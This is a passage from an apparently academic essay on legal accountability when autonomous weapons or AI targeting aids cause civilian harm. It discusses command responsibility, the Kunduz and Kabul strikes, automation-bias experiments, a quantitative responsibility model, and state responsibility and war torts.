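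This is hard to reconcile with the Bemba judges' view that influence is not control. A developer who chose the training data two years earlier usually cannot stop an attack or withdraw the system. For this reason, Buchan and Tsagourias exclude developers, manufacturers and the officials who authorise a weapon. They make a rare exception for a programmer outside the chain of command who makes the final programming decisions, if the field commander relies on those decisions without question.

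The new category is also less necessary for decision-support systems than it might be for autonomous weapons, because the person who approves each target is a subordinate in the ordinary sense. If he approves strikes that he knows will hit civilians, his superior can be liable under the existing doctrine, however the software is classified.

### Spadaro's objections

Spadaro begins with the relationship between superior and subordinate. Article 28 uses the word "forces", which commentators take to mean organised armed forces, groups and units, and a person is not in a military hierarchy with his equipment. Commanders withdraw, replace and restrict all their weapons, including artillery, but nobody infers from this that the weapons are subordinates. The Bemba list supports her because it includes control over weapons as evidence of control over the people who fight with them.

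Command responsibility deals with people who can decide to commit a crime against their commander's wishes, which is why he has to instruct, watch and discipline them. If a drone only does what its design and surroundings cause it to do, the law can already deal with its user as someone who attacks with a weapon. A defender of the analogy could reply that effective control is a practical matter, and that a commander may have more control over a drone he can call off than over a drunken platoon, but this does not make the two kinds of control alike.

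Spadaro next objects that a superior's liability derives from someone else's crime. The legal scholar Guénaël Mettraux holds that the subordinate must have committed an offence with all its elements, including the mental one, which a machine cannot do. Spadaro sees no convincing reason to relax this requirement, and warns that doing so would make whoever is supposedly in control liable for negligence, contrary to the principle of no punishment without guilt.

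Her third objection concerns the commander's duties. The Bemba trial judges identified three: to prevent crimes, to repress them, and to submit them to the competent authorities. A commander can prevent some of a machine's errors, but he has no disciplinary power over it and no court would try it. In her view, the machine was never his subordinate, because he cannot perform the second and third duties.

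This last argument is weaker than the others. The judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them, or submit them to the authorities, so a commander who can only prevent them might still have it. The law also requires only measures within his power. A court could therefore disregard the duties he cannot perform and convict him for failing to prevent the attack, if the first two objections did not already rule out a conviction.

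### Subordinates who are excused

Buchan and Tsagourias use mental impairment to argue that a superior can be liable even if his subordinate is not guilty. Suppose a soldier in a psychotic state shoots several villagers after his captain has heard him threaten them for days. A court might acquit the soldier because of his illness, but hardly anyone would want to excuse the captain. By the same reasoning, a commander could be liable for a machine as for a subordinate, even though the machine cannot be guilty.

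The legal scholar Chantal Meloni separates justifications from excuses. If a subordinate kills in self-defence, the killing is justified and therefore lawful, so the superior is not liable. Insanity excuses the subordinate, but the killing remains unlawful. The superior can still be liable for failing to prevent or report it, though not for failing to punish a subordinate who cannot lawfully be punished.

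Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, while a machine can never form a guilty intention. That is true, but the rarity of excuses does not explain why the captain should be liable in one case and not the other. If he had filled a whole platoon with dangerously ill men, he would deserve more blame.

A better reply is that excused people often have the intention the crime requires. The psychotic soldier may well have meant to kill the villagers, even if he could not understand that it was wrong. A fourteen-year-old whose unit burns down a village may mean to burn it down. The International Criminal Court cannot try him because of his age, but his age does not change what he did or intended. Both may have committed a complete offence, even though they are not punished under the law.

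Some people who kill lack even the intention. A man so deluded that he takes the villagers for trees does not mean to kill anyone, and neither does a small child who pulls the pin from a grenade. The machine resembles them, and it also resembles a sane soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a lorry. That soldier commits no war crime, so his commander is not liable as his superior, even if better training would have prevented the mistake. If the soldier's outward act were enough to make his commander liable, commanders would become war criminals through the honest mistakes of soldiers they had trained carelessly.

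The outward act also often doesn't show whether an attack was unlawful. A shell that kills an ambulance driver may be part of a deliberate attack on the ambulance, a mistake, or a lawful attack on a tank nearby. Which it is depends largely on what the attackers aimed at and what they knew or could have expected. The proposal to disregard the mental element would work better for the shooting of a bound prisoner, where the act alone shows the wrong, but autonomous weapons are much more likely to make targeting errors than to commit that kind of crime.

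Treating command responsibility as neglect of duty does not remove the problem. The Yugoslavia tribunal took that view in the case of the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović, but it still held that a commander is responsible "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates". According to Spadaro, most scholars and judges now think a superior is responsible for the crimes themselves.

### Duties over operators and programmers

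Superiors keep their ordinary duties over the people who use the weapon. A colonel whose captain operates an autonomous drone must take reasonable measures to prevent the captain from committing war crimes with it. Spadaro derives these measures from earlier cases. The colonel should see that operators learn how the system works, how it may malfunction and how to switch it off. He can decide how much autonomy a mission allows and where and when the drone may fly, and he should obtain reports after attacks. He must also understand the technology well enough to judge whether his unit is using it lawfully.

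Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes the doctrine as a model for defining "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons that has no agreed meaning. The doctrine seems well suited to this because it sets out what a commander must know and be able to do, which is useful even where a court could not convict him.

The colonel's liability still depends on the captain's. The first time the drone attacks civilians unexpectedly, the captain probably lacks the intent for a war crime, so the colonel is not liable either. Spadaro argues that the failure puts both on notice. If the captain then commits a war crime by using the faulty drone again, the colonel is liable, provided he knew or should have known this would happen and did not try to prevent it. He may have to ground the drone until engineers fix it.

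But after one failure, the captain knows only that there is a risk, and the Rome Statute usually requires virtual certainty. If the drone fails again, there may still be no crime for the colonel to answer for. The lower standard of "should have known" applies only to the superior, and only after a subordinate has met the higher one.

This can perversely protect a superior who hides a risk from his subordinate. Suppose the colonel reads an alarming test report and hides it from the captain, who launches the drone in good faith. The captain has committed no crime, so the colonel cannot be liable as his superior. A prosecutor would have to prove that the colonel committed the crime himself, perhaps by using the captain as an innocent instrument, and that he had the necessary intent or knowledge. If the report showed only a moderate risk, the prosecution would probably fail.

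Likewise, a programmer's employer can be liable as a superior only if the programmer committed a war crime.

### Whether existing doctrine is enough

West considers fears of an accountability gap overblown. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon worked, authorised a use consistent with its purpose and the laws of war, and met his legal duties if it malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it. In her view, a commander who fails on any of these points is liable for a resulting war crime, directly or as a superior.

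The condition that there must be a war crime can be hard to meet. A commander who did not bother to learn how the weapon worked fails her first question, but his ignorance may also mean that he did not intend or know of the attack on civilians. If nobody else did, there is no war crime for which he could be liable. Human Rights Watch (2015) granted that a robot's autonomy might make command responsibility relevant, because it makes the robot legally similar to a soldier in some ways. It concluded, however, that commanders would still escape liability in most cases.

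West concedes that nobody is criminally liable if hardware or software fails in a way no one could have foreseen, and relies on state responsibility instead. She also argues that AI should be judged by whether it reduces the existing ability to hold people liable. Many people contribute to every modern weapon, and a careless artillery officer can also escape a war crimes conviction. Her claim that much of the accountability gap predates AI is therefore stronger than her claim that existing doctrine is sufficient. However, an autonomous weapon removes one possible defendant, the soldier who would have selected the target.

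Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, expect that the theory of command responsibility will have to change because AI-enabled weapons challenge commanders in ways that earlier "smart" weapons did not. Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, find the theoretical basis of command responsibility robust. They have significant concerns about applying it in practice, but don't think these concerns rule it out.

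Part of the disagreement is about terminology. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns against using "command responsibility" in a sense that departs from international criminal law. The law professor James Kraska avoids this confusion by writing about "command accountability". Spadaro explains that this wider concept includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. A navy can dismiss a captain after a collision even if he was asleep in his cabin, because it holds him accountable for how his crew ran the ship. If an officer's drone attacked civilians, an army could likewise remove him without first proving what he knew.

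Kraska's concept describes military practice well, and it does not require a guilty machine or subordinate. But the officer's superiors decide whether to act, and they may have approved the weapon themselves. Dismissal is also a light penalty for a reckless killing. The victims' families, who are often citizens of the enemy state, have no part in the decision.

### The ambulance under each reading

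The ambulance case shows how much the choice between these readings matters. A captain launches the drone against military lorries, and it destroys an ambulance. He had not opened a test report containing a warning that one flight in ten would do this, and his colonel had never asked about the tests.

| Reading | The captain | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is a weapon (Spadaro) | Not guilty, because he did not know the risk | The colonel is not guilty, because the captain committed no crime |
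| The drone is a subordinate, and its wrongful act is enough (Buchan and Tsagourias) | Guilty if he had effective control and should have known that the drone would attack an ambulance | The colonel may be guilty on the same terms, but the developers are not |
| The drone is a subordinate, but the crime must be complete | Not guilty, because the drone has no mens rea | The colonel is not guilty for the same reason |
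| The drone is a "digital subordinate" (Scharf and Bazzy, extended to weapons) | Guilty if he should have known | The developers and procurement officers may be guilty too |
| Existing doctrine is enough (West) | At fault for not understanding the drone, but guilty only if there was a war crime | The colonel is guilty only if a subordinate committed a war crime |
| Command accountability (Kraska) | Open to dismissal or other discipline | The colonel is open to the same |

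The captain's conviction is uncertain even on Buchan and Tsagourias's reading. If the drone had no radio link, he could argue that he had no effective control once it was in the air. He could also argue that a one-in-ten risk does not mean the drone was "about to" attack an ambulance, as Article 28 requires. A conviction would also raise the problem of fair labelling again, this time for an officer who had only been careless.

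A separate, lesser crime of careless deployment would avoid these difficulties. The prosecutor would have to prove what the captain failed to do before the launch, and the court would not need to decide whether a drone can be anyone's subordinate.

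## Errors by machines, by soldiers and by both together

A soldier who fires on an ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for an enemy tank is not a war criminal, even if he was grossly careless. Heller uses this fact in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* to challenge the argument that nobody can be punished for the errors of autonomous weapons. He accepts that nobody will be criminally responsible for some of these errors, but argues that this is a reason to prohibit the weapons only if the resulting gap in criminal accountability is larger than the one human soldiers already leave.

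### Heller's comparison

Heller gives many examples of soldiers who kill civilians without committing a crime. Wind carries bombs away from a military base and into a civilian area. A soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby, and dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. A drone operator mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters. A soldier shoots a small child because he thinks the child's stuffed animal is a grenade. The soldiers in these cases all lack the mens rea for a war crime, as does an officer whose drone fails without warning.

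Heller also answers the objection that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. He thinks having many people involved may help a prosecutor, because only one of them needs to have known of the danger for someone to be held responsible. Suppose a weapon confuses police and army uniforms and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the problem, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. But the officer committed no crime for the programmer to aid, and knowing about a weakness in the software is very different from intending the deaths.

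Heller is most concerned with whether machines will make errors that no one can be punished for more often than soldiers do. He expects machines to make fewer eventually, because psychologists have found that people under stress see what they expect to see, tire quickly and act on fear or anger.

However, a lower error rate does not guarantee a smaller gap. In an invented example, soldiers wrongly attack civilians 20 times in 1,000 attacks, 15 times by honest mistake and 5 times on purpose. Machines doing the same job wrongly attack civilians 10 times, always by mistake. Using machines reduces the number of wrongful attacks with nobody to punish from 15 to 10, but raises their share of all wrongful attacks from three quarters to 100%. Most civilians would presumably still choose the machines, since it is better to escape an attack than to see the attacker on trial. But if machines are so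 cheap that the army carries out 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, there will be 30 wrongful attacks with nobody to punish, twice as many as with soldiers.

### The strikes on Kunduz and Kabul

Two American air strikes in Afghanistan suggest how large the existing gap is. On October 3, 2015, an AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). It killed 42 people and wounded about 37, according to DW's *US military* (2016). The crew believed they were firing at an insurgent-held site about 400 metres from the hospital.

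Three generals investigated, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. According to a summary by CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, they found that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground had known the target was a hospital. They blamed a combination of human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures, and said fatigue had contributed. The Press Herald reported that the hospital was on the military's no-strike list but that the crew had no access to it. MSF staff began to alert American officials at about 2:19 a.m. The warning passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground halted the attack at about 2:38, according to the passage of the investigation report that Texas Public Radio (2016) quoted. MSF maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour.

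The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But CENTCOM said the investigators had not found a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts". The investigators identified sixteen people, including a general, whose conduct might call for administrative or disciplinary action. Their superiors took measures ranging from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an independent investigation.

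The second strike was in Kabul on August 29, 2021, a few days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans at the airport. American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla they believed was about to be used in another attack, and destroyed it with a missile from a drone. They killed Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*).

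Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him as attributing it to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but that nobody noticed at the time. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he instead described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Two senior generals then considered his findings and recommended no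 disciplinary action, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted their advice.

The two strikes killed 52 people, and no court tried anyone for them. Heller is therefore right that the human accountability gap is large, but the law is only part of the cause. At Kunduz, the commander found that people had broken the law of war, and armies can prosecute soldiers for neglecting their duty even if they did not commit a war crime. Senior officers instead decided that reprimands were enough.

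It is hard to say whether a machine would have done better. An autonomous system loaded with the no-strike list might not have fired on the hospital, and the US military did begin to load the list onto its aircraft before take-off. Software might also have spotted the child in the Kabul video. But the main error in Kabul was about who was driving the car and why. Recognition software would have correctly identified the car as a Corolla, but its users would have given it the same mistaken intelligence.

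Heller's comparison also omits the people who answer for a mistake that is not a crime. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He would have welcomed software that pointed out contradictions in the evidence, but he argues that in close ground combat a person must still decide whether to kill, because machines compute and do not judge.

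His story is weak evidence for the quality of human judgement, which failed on that occasion despite every advantage. It better supports the claim that a person can take responsibility for an honest mistake in a way that a machine cannot. However, the Kabul strike shows that human decision-making does not guarantee accountability, since people made every decision and no individual had to answer for the result.

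### How mistakes arise and go unpunished

Bo quotes a 2024 article on "mistakes" in war, in which Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan explain how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved believes someone else was at fault. The specialist who prepares the target may feel the commander forced an unrealistically low estimate of casualties. The commander can believe the strike was within the permitted limits and the information was good. Afterwards both can blame the intelligence, for example because it gave no warning that the strike would set off secondary explosions.

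Each mistake may be honest, but an army that treats every one as an isolated accident will not see the pattern. If analysts have overlooked children in drone video ten times, the eleventh mistake may still be honest, but generals who know about the first ten and have changed nothing can no longer say they did not know of the risk.

In her 2025 reply to Heller, Bo grants that soldiers make many errors and that the law already leaves most of them unpunished, but she doubts that anyone can compare this gap with the one for autonomous weapons. There are no adequate statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target. The surveys of American troops in Iraq, for example, counted how many people admitted misconduct, not how many attacks were mistaken. States have also not agreed on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. Even equal error rates might not settle the argument,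 because medical studies suggest that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from other people.

Bo also argues that human errors are increasingly difficult to separate from machine errors. People choose and label the data that a system learns from, and they decide which patterns of behaviour count as suspicious. The system's output then influences what other people notice and decide. She cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik on "forced errors", which are human mistakes that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. The Kunduz strike is close to a forced error, because the crew did not have the list that would have identified the hospital. Even Heller's human benchmark therefore includes equipment failures.

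Bo's last objection is that an existing gap does not justify another one. She argues that lawyers should ask why so many deaths go unpunished and adapt the rules on criminal responsibility to errors that people and machines make together. This is a good argument for reform, but it does not refute Heller. If autonomous weapons did cause fewer unpunished deaths, banning them would leave the older and larger gap as it was. A state could use the safer weapon and still improve its investigations. Neither Heller nor his critics have the statistics to show whether the machine's gap will be smaller or larger.

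### Software that proposes and people who approve

Armies already use decision-support systems, which may find targets in the same way as autonomous weapon systems. A person still decides whether to attack the targets these systems propose, but an army could later remove that step.

The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for the air force to bomb. Bo quotes one of the magazine's sources, who said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure the person was male. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

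*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the report that decisions were made within seconds was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, it says the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required.

These accounts imply different faults. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 people who are not fighters, 10 of them women. An analyst who checks only the sex of each target will remove the 10 women and leave the 90 men on it. If the +972 source was right, the human check was nearly worthless, and whoever set the pace is as much to blame as the analysts. If Kahn and colleagues are right, senior officers chose how much doubt to accept. An investigator could then establish responsibility more easily, by asking who set the threshold and what error rate they expected.

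The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. The system helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine announced in 2025 that all levels of its forces were using its Delta system, which combines data from battlefield sensors.

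Faster software could take over clerical work and leave officers more time to think about each target. But when twenty people do the work of 2,000, each target is likely to receive less human attention unless commanders set aside time for it. The published figures on Maven cover speed and staffing, but not the proportion of targets that turned out to be wrong.

### Experiments on reliance on machine advice

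Human approval is a safeguard only if the approver can recognise bad advice and is willing to reject it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol one of the images had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

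Participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, only a little better than guessing. The task was deliberately artificial, and people easily doubt their memory of a symbol that flashes past. An analyst with a clear picture and time to study it might be harder to sway.

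In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 future officers, all cadets at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing, but it was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

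In the easier rounds with an algorithm, cadets switched from their own answer to a wrong one in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm.

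Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include those in which the algorithm confirmed someone's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

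Advice can also influence how soldiers value lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same with the robot as with the person. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come simply from being asked again. The result still matters for proportionality judgments, because an officer has no correct answer against which to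 check the software's recommendation.

Experience in a job seems to reduce overreliance on AI, but not reliably. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that overreliance was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own work. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of scans they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

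The radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made them less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people overrelied more on systems that were always highly accurate than on those whose accuracy varied. A better machine can therefore make its supervisor less useful. Suppose a system is wrong about one target in 20 and its operator catches half the errors, leaving one target in 40 wrong. Engineers improve the system until it is wrong about only one in 200, but the operator now trusts it and catches one error in ten. The final error rate is much lower, at about one target in 222, but that accuracy is due almost entirely to the engineers.

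Teaching operators to distrust machines would not be safe either. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

### Blame for the nearest human

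The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has studied whom people blame when automated systems fail. Bo recounts that in some aviation accidents, automated systems had taken over more and more control of the flight, but responsibility remained with the pilot. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

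An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 in an hour. If one of them is a family's home, investigators will easily find the analyst's name on the approval. They will have more trouble tracing the official who set the pace or the engineer who chose the training data. The analyst then takes more blame than they deserve, which is the reverse of a responsibility gap, where no one takes the blame.

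An analyst who knows that 20 seconds is too short to check anything, and approves the target anyway, has still done something wrong, even if a superior set the pace. Fair investigators would establish how much information and time the analyst had, and whether the analyst could realistically have refused. They would then ask the same questions about the people who designed the procedure.

### A measure of the operator's contribution

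Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to calculate how much a human operator contributes. The measure in Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, uses entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. If an action Z has possible outcomes with probabilities p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

For a choice between attacking and holding fire, the entropy is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if the outcome is certain. Let Y be the machine's recommendation, and let H(Z | Y) be the average uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known. In the simple case where the machine only classifies targets and a person makes the final decision, the operator's share of responsibility is

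Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The full version replaces Y with everything the machine has measured, inferred and recommended.

If the operator always follows the advice, the recommendation determines the action, so H(Z | Y) and the operator's share are both 0. If the action is statistically independent of the recommendation, knowing the recommendation removes no uncertainty about the action, so H(Z | Y) equals H(Z) and the share is 1.

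Independence in this sense requires more than making up one's own mind. The following cases assume that half the vehicles are tanks, that the machine recommends attacking half the vehicles, and that any errors by the operator and the machine are unrelated.

| How the operator decides | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the recommendation | 0 |
| Follows it, except for a random one in ten | 0.47 |
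| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Ignores it and is right 90% of the time, as is the machine | 0.68 |
| Ignores it and is always right, as is the machine | 0 |
| Always does the opposite of what it recommends | 0 |

The formula measures how much of the variation in the outcome the machine's output leaves unexplained, not how carefully the operator thought or whether the operator could have acted differently. An operator who decides by tossing a coin therefore gets the highest possible score, while one who judges targets perfectly without looking at the output of an equally perfect machine gets the lowest.

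Douer and Meyer used the formula to study a simulated weapon with an operator who knows how good the machine is and makes the best possible use of its advice. They found that the operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. They conclude that a rule requiring a human "in the loop" may achieve very little. Operators contribute more when they have their own sources of information, or when they value the possible outcomes very differently from the machine's designers and so rely less on its advice.

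In the model, the operator's and the machine's abilities are fixed, and time is not a variable. It therefore gives an analyst with 20 seconds the same score as one with 20 minutes if their decisions have the same statistical pattern. It also does not distinguish between a weapon that waits for approval and one that fires unless the operator stops it. The score is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular death.

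Douer and Meyer describe the score as a measure of causal responsibility, not moral or legal responsibility. An analyst who approves every recommendation, knowing that one in ten is wrong, scores zero but may still be reckless, because he could have refused. The score is more useful before deployment. If tests show that operators almost never change the outcome, the army should not count their approval as a precaution. It needs another way to protect civilians from the system's errors.

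## State responsibility, compensation and new rules

State responsibility is the duty of a state to stop and repair its breaches of international law, whether or not any individual is guilty. The family of the ambulance driver may therefore have a claim against the officer's state even if no court convicts the officer, his colonel or the programmers. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001, and international courts rely on them heavily. Under these rules, a state owes reparation if the harmful conduct breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law counts the conduct as the state's own.

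### Attribution

Under Article 4 of the Commission's rules, the conduct of any state organ, including the army, counts as the conduct of the state. Article 7 extends this to soldiers who disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. In 2005 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held Uganda responsible for its troops' killing and torture of civilians in Congo. The court considered it irrelevant whether the soldiers had acted against instructions.

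The combatant analogy matters a great deal for command responsibility, but it makes no difference to state responsibility. If the drone that destroyed the ambulance is a weapon, the officer attacked with it, and his act is the state's act. If the drone is a fighter, it belongs to the armed forces, and the state is responsible for what it does even if it ignored its orders, as it would be for a disobedient soldier. Article 91 refers to "persons", but the state could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a drone is not a person, because persons in its forces sent the drone out.

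Attribution to a state is doubtful mainly when an outsider takes control of the weapon. If an enemy hacker redirects a drone, its attacks are not attributable to the state that launched it, although that state may have failed to secure it.

State responsibility also helps when knowledge is divided among individuals. If a colonel hides an alarming test report from his captain, perhaps neither has committed a war crime. But both act for the same state, which can hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution when the warning was in its files.

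### Whether an unforeseen error is a breach

The Commission's rules contain no general requirement of fault. Whether fault matters depends on the particular obligation, and lawyers disagree about whether it matters for the rule of distinction. On one reading, the rule forbids directing an attack at civilians, and an attacker who reasonably mistakes an ambulance for a lorry has not done that. On a stricter reading, the state has attacked an ambulance, and its reasons affect only what individuals deserve. Military lawyers tend to prefer the first reading because, under the rules on attack, commanders are judged by the information available to them.

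The rule on precautions often makes it unnecessary to decide which error caused the harm. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs on Ayder, a neighbourhood of the Ethiopian town of Mekele, and killed 53 civilians. The commission that heard the two countries' claims was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit Ayder. It thought that both aircraft's aiming computers might have held the same wrong data, or that a pilot might have released his bombs too early. In 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, without deciding which error had occurred. The pilots and programmers had almost no experience, and Eritrea had done too little afterwards to prevent a repetition.

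An army that launches a drone without reading its test report is in much the same position as Eritrea. But if a drone passes thorough tests and then fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, an army that took every feasible precaution may have committed no breach, and so owe no reparation. State responsibility is therefore weakest for the failures West relies on it to cover.

Proof can also be a problem, because the state that used the drone usually holds the test results and any recordings. Courts can make some allowance for this. In 1949 the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on inference to show that Albania had known of a minefield in its waters, because Albania controlled the area where direct evidence might have been found.

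### Reparation and who can claim it

A state responsible for a continuing breach must end it and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. For software, this duty may matter more than compensation. Convicting a soldier removes one dangerous person from the army, but a fault in a targeting program is in every copy, so the state has to repair or ground every weapon that runs the program to end the breach.

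The state must also repair the damage by restoring what it can, compensating for the rest, and acknowledging or apologising for the wrong where money is not enough. Victims seldom have anywhere to claim this. Generally, only their state can bring an international claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and asked for more than $11 billion. The court awarded it $325 million in 2022.

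Individuals who sue a state in another country's courts are usually blocked by state immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not judge another state. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had breached this rule by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Suing in the responsible state's own courts is rarely easier. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected claims over a 2009 air strike that killed many civilians near Kunduz. A German colonel had ordered the strike on two fuel tankers. The court held that German law on the liability of officials did not cover military operations abroad, and that the colonel had not breached his duty in any case.

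States sometimes pay without accepting liability. After an American gunship destroyed the MSF hospital in Kunduz, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded. In 1996, after Iran had gone to the International Court of Justice over the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down, the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The difference between the two cases suggests that victims receive much more when a government can press their claim.

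Mass claims have worked best after a clear defeat. The UN Compensation Commission paid about $52 billion for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, using Iraqi oil revenue. Claimants had to show that the invasion had caused their loss, but not that a particular attack was unlawful. Ukraine may eventually get a similar commission. The Council of Europe has set up a register of war damage, and in December 2025 more than thirty states signed a convention for a commission to decide the claims. The relatives of the three people killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have to show who or what selected the target. The convention does not settle where the money would come from.

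### War torts

In a 2016 article, *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons*, Crootof proposed a remedy for the unforeseeable case. A tort is a wrong for which a court orders compensation rather than punishment. She defined a war tort as a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state is responsible. She argued that states should be strictly liable when an autonomous weapon system causes such a violation, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had taken all reasonable care.

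Crootof reasoned that criminal law exists to condemn people for moral wrongs and therefore requires a guilty mind. Tort law can instead determine who should bear a loss. It grew during the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured many people without anyone intending it. Autonomous weapons likewise produce accidents that resemble crimes, such as the sinking of a cruise ship. Crootof thought a ban unlikely and possibly harmful, so she wanted the states that benefit from these weapons to pay for the resulting accidents.

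Strict liability also gives a state a reason to improve a weapon that is already lawful. Suppose a drone wrongly destroys an ambulance once in 500 flights, and the state pays $1 million in compensation each time. The expected compensation is $2,000 a flight, so a better sensor that halves the error rate is worth buying if it costs less than $1,000 a flight. If the state pays only when it is at fault, and its precautions already meet the legal standard, buying the sensor saves it nothing.

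In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extended the proposal to every kind of weapon and to civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. She had come to see the accountability gap as built into the laws of war, which give civilians no individual remedy for the loss of a home or a relative, and no remedy of any kind if the attack was lawful.

| What happened | State responsibility | War torts, 2016 | War torts, 2022 |
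|---|---|---|---|
| The officer wanted to destroy an ambulance | The state pays | The state pays | The state pays |
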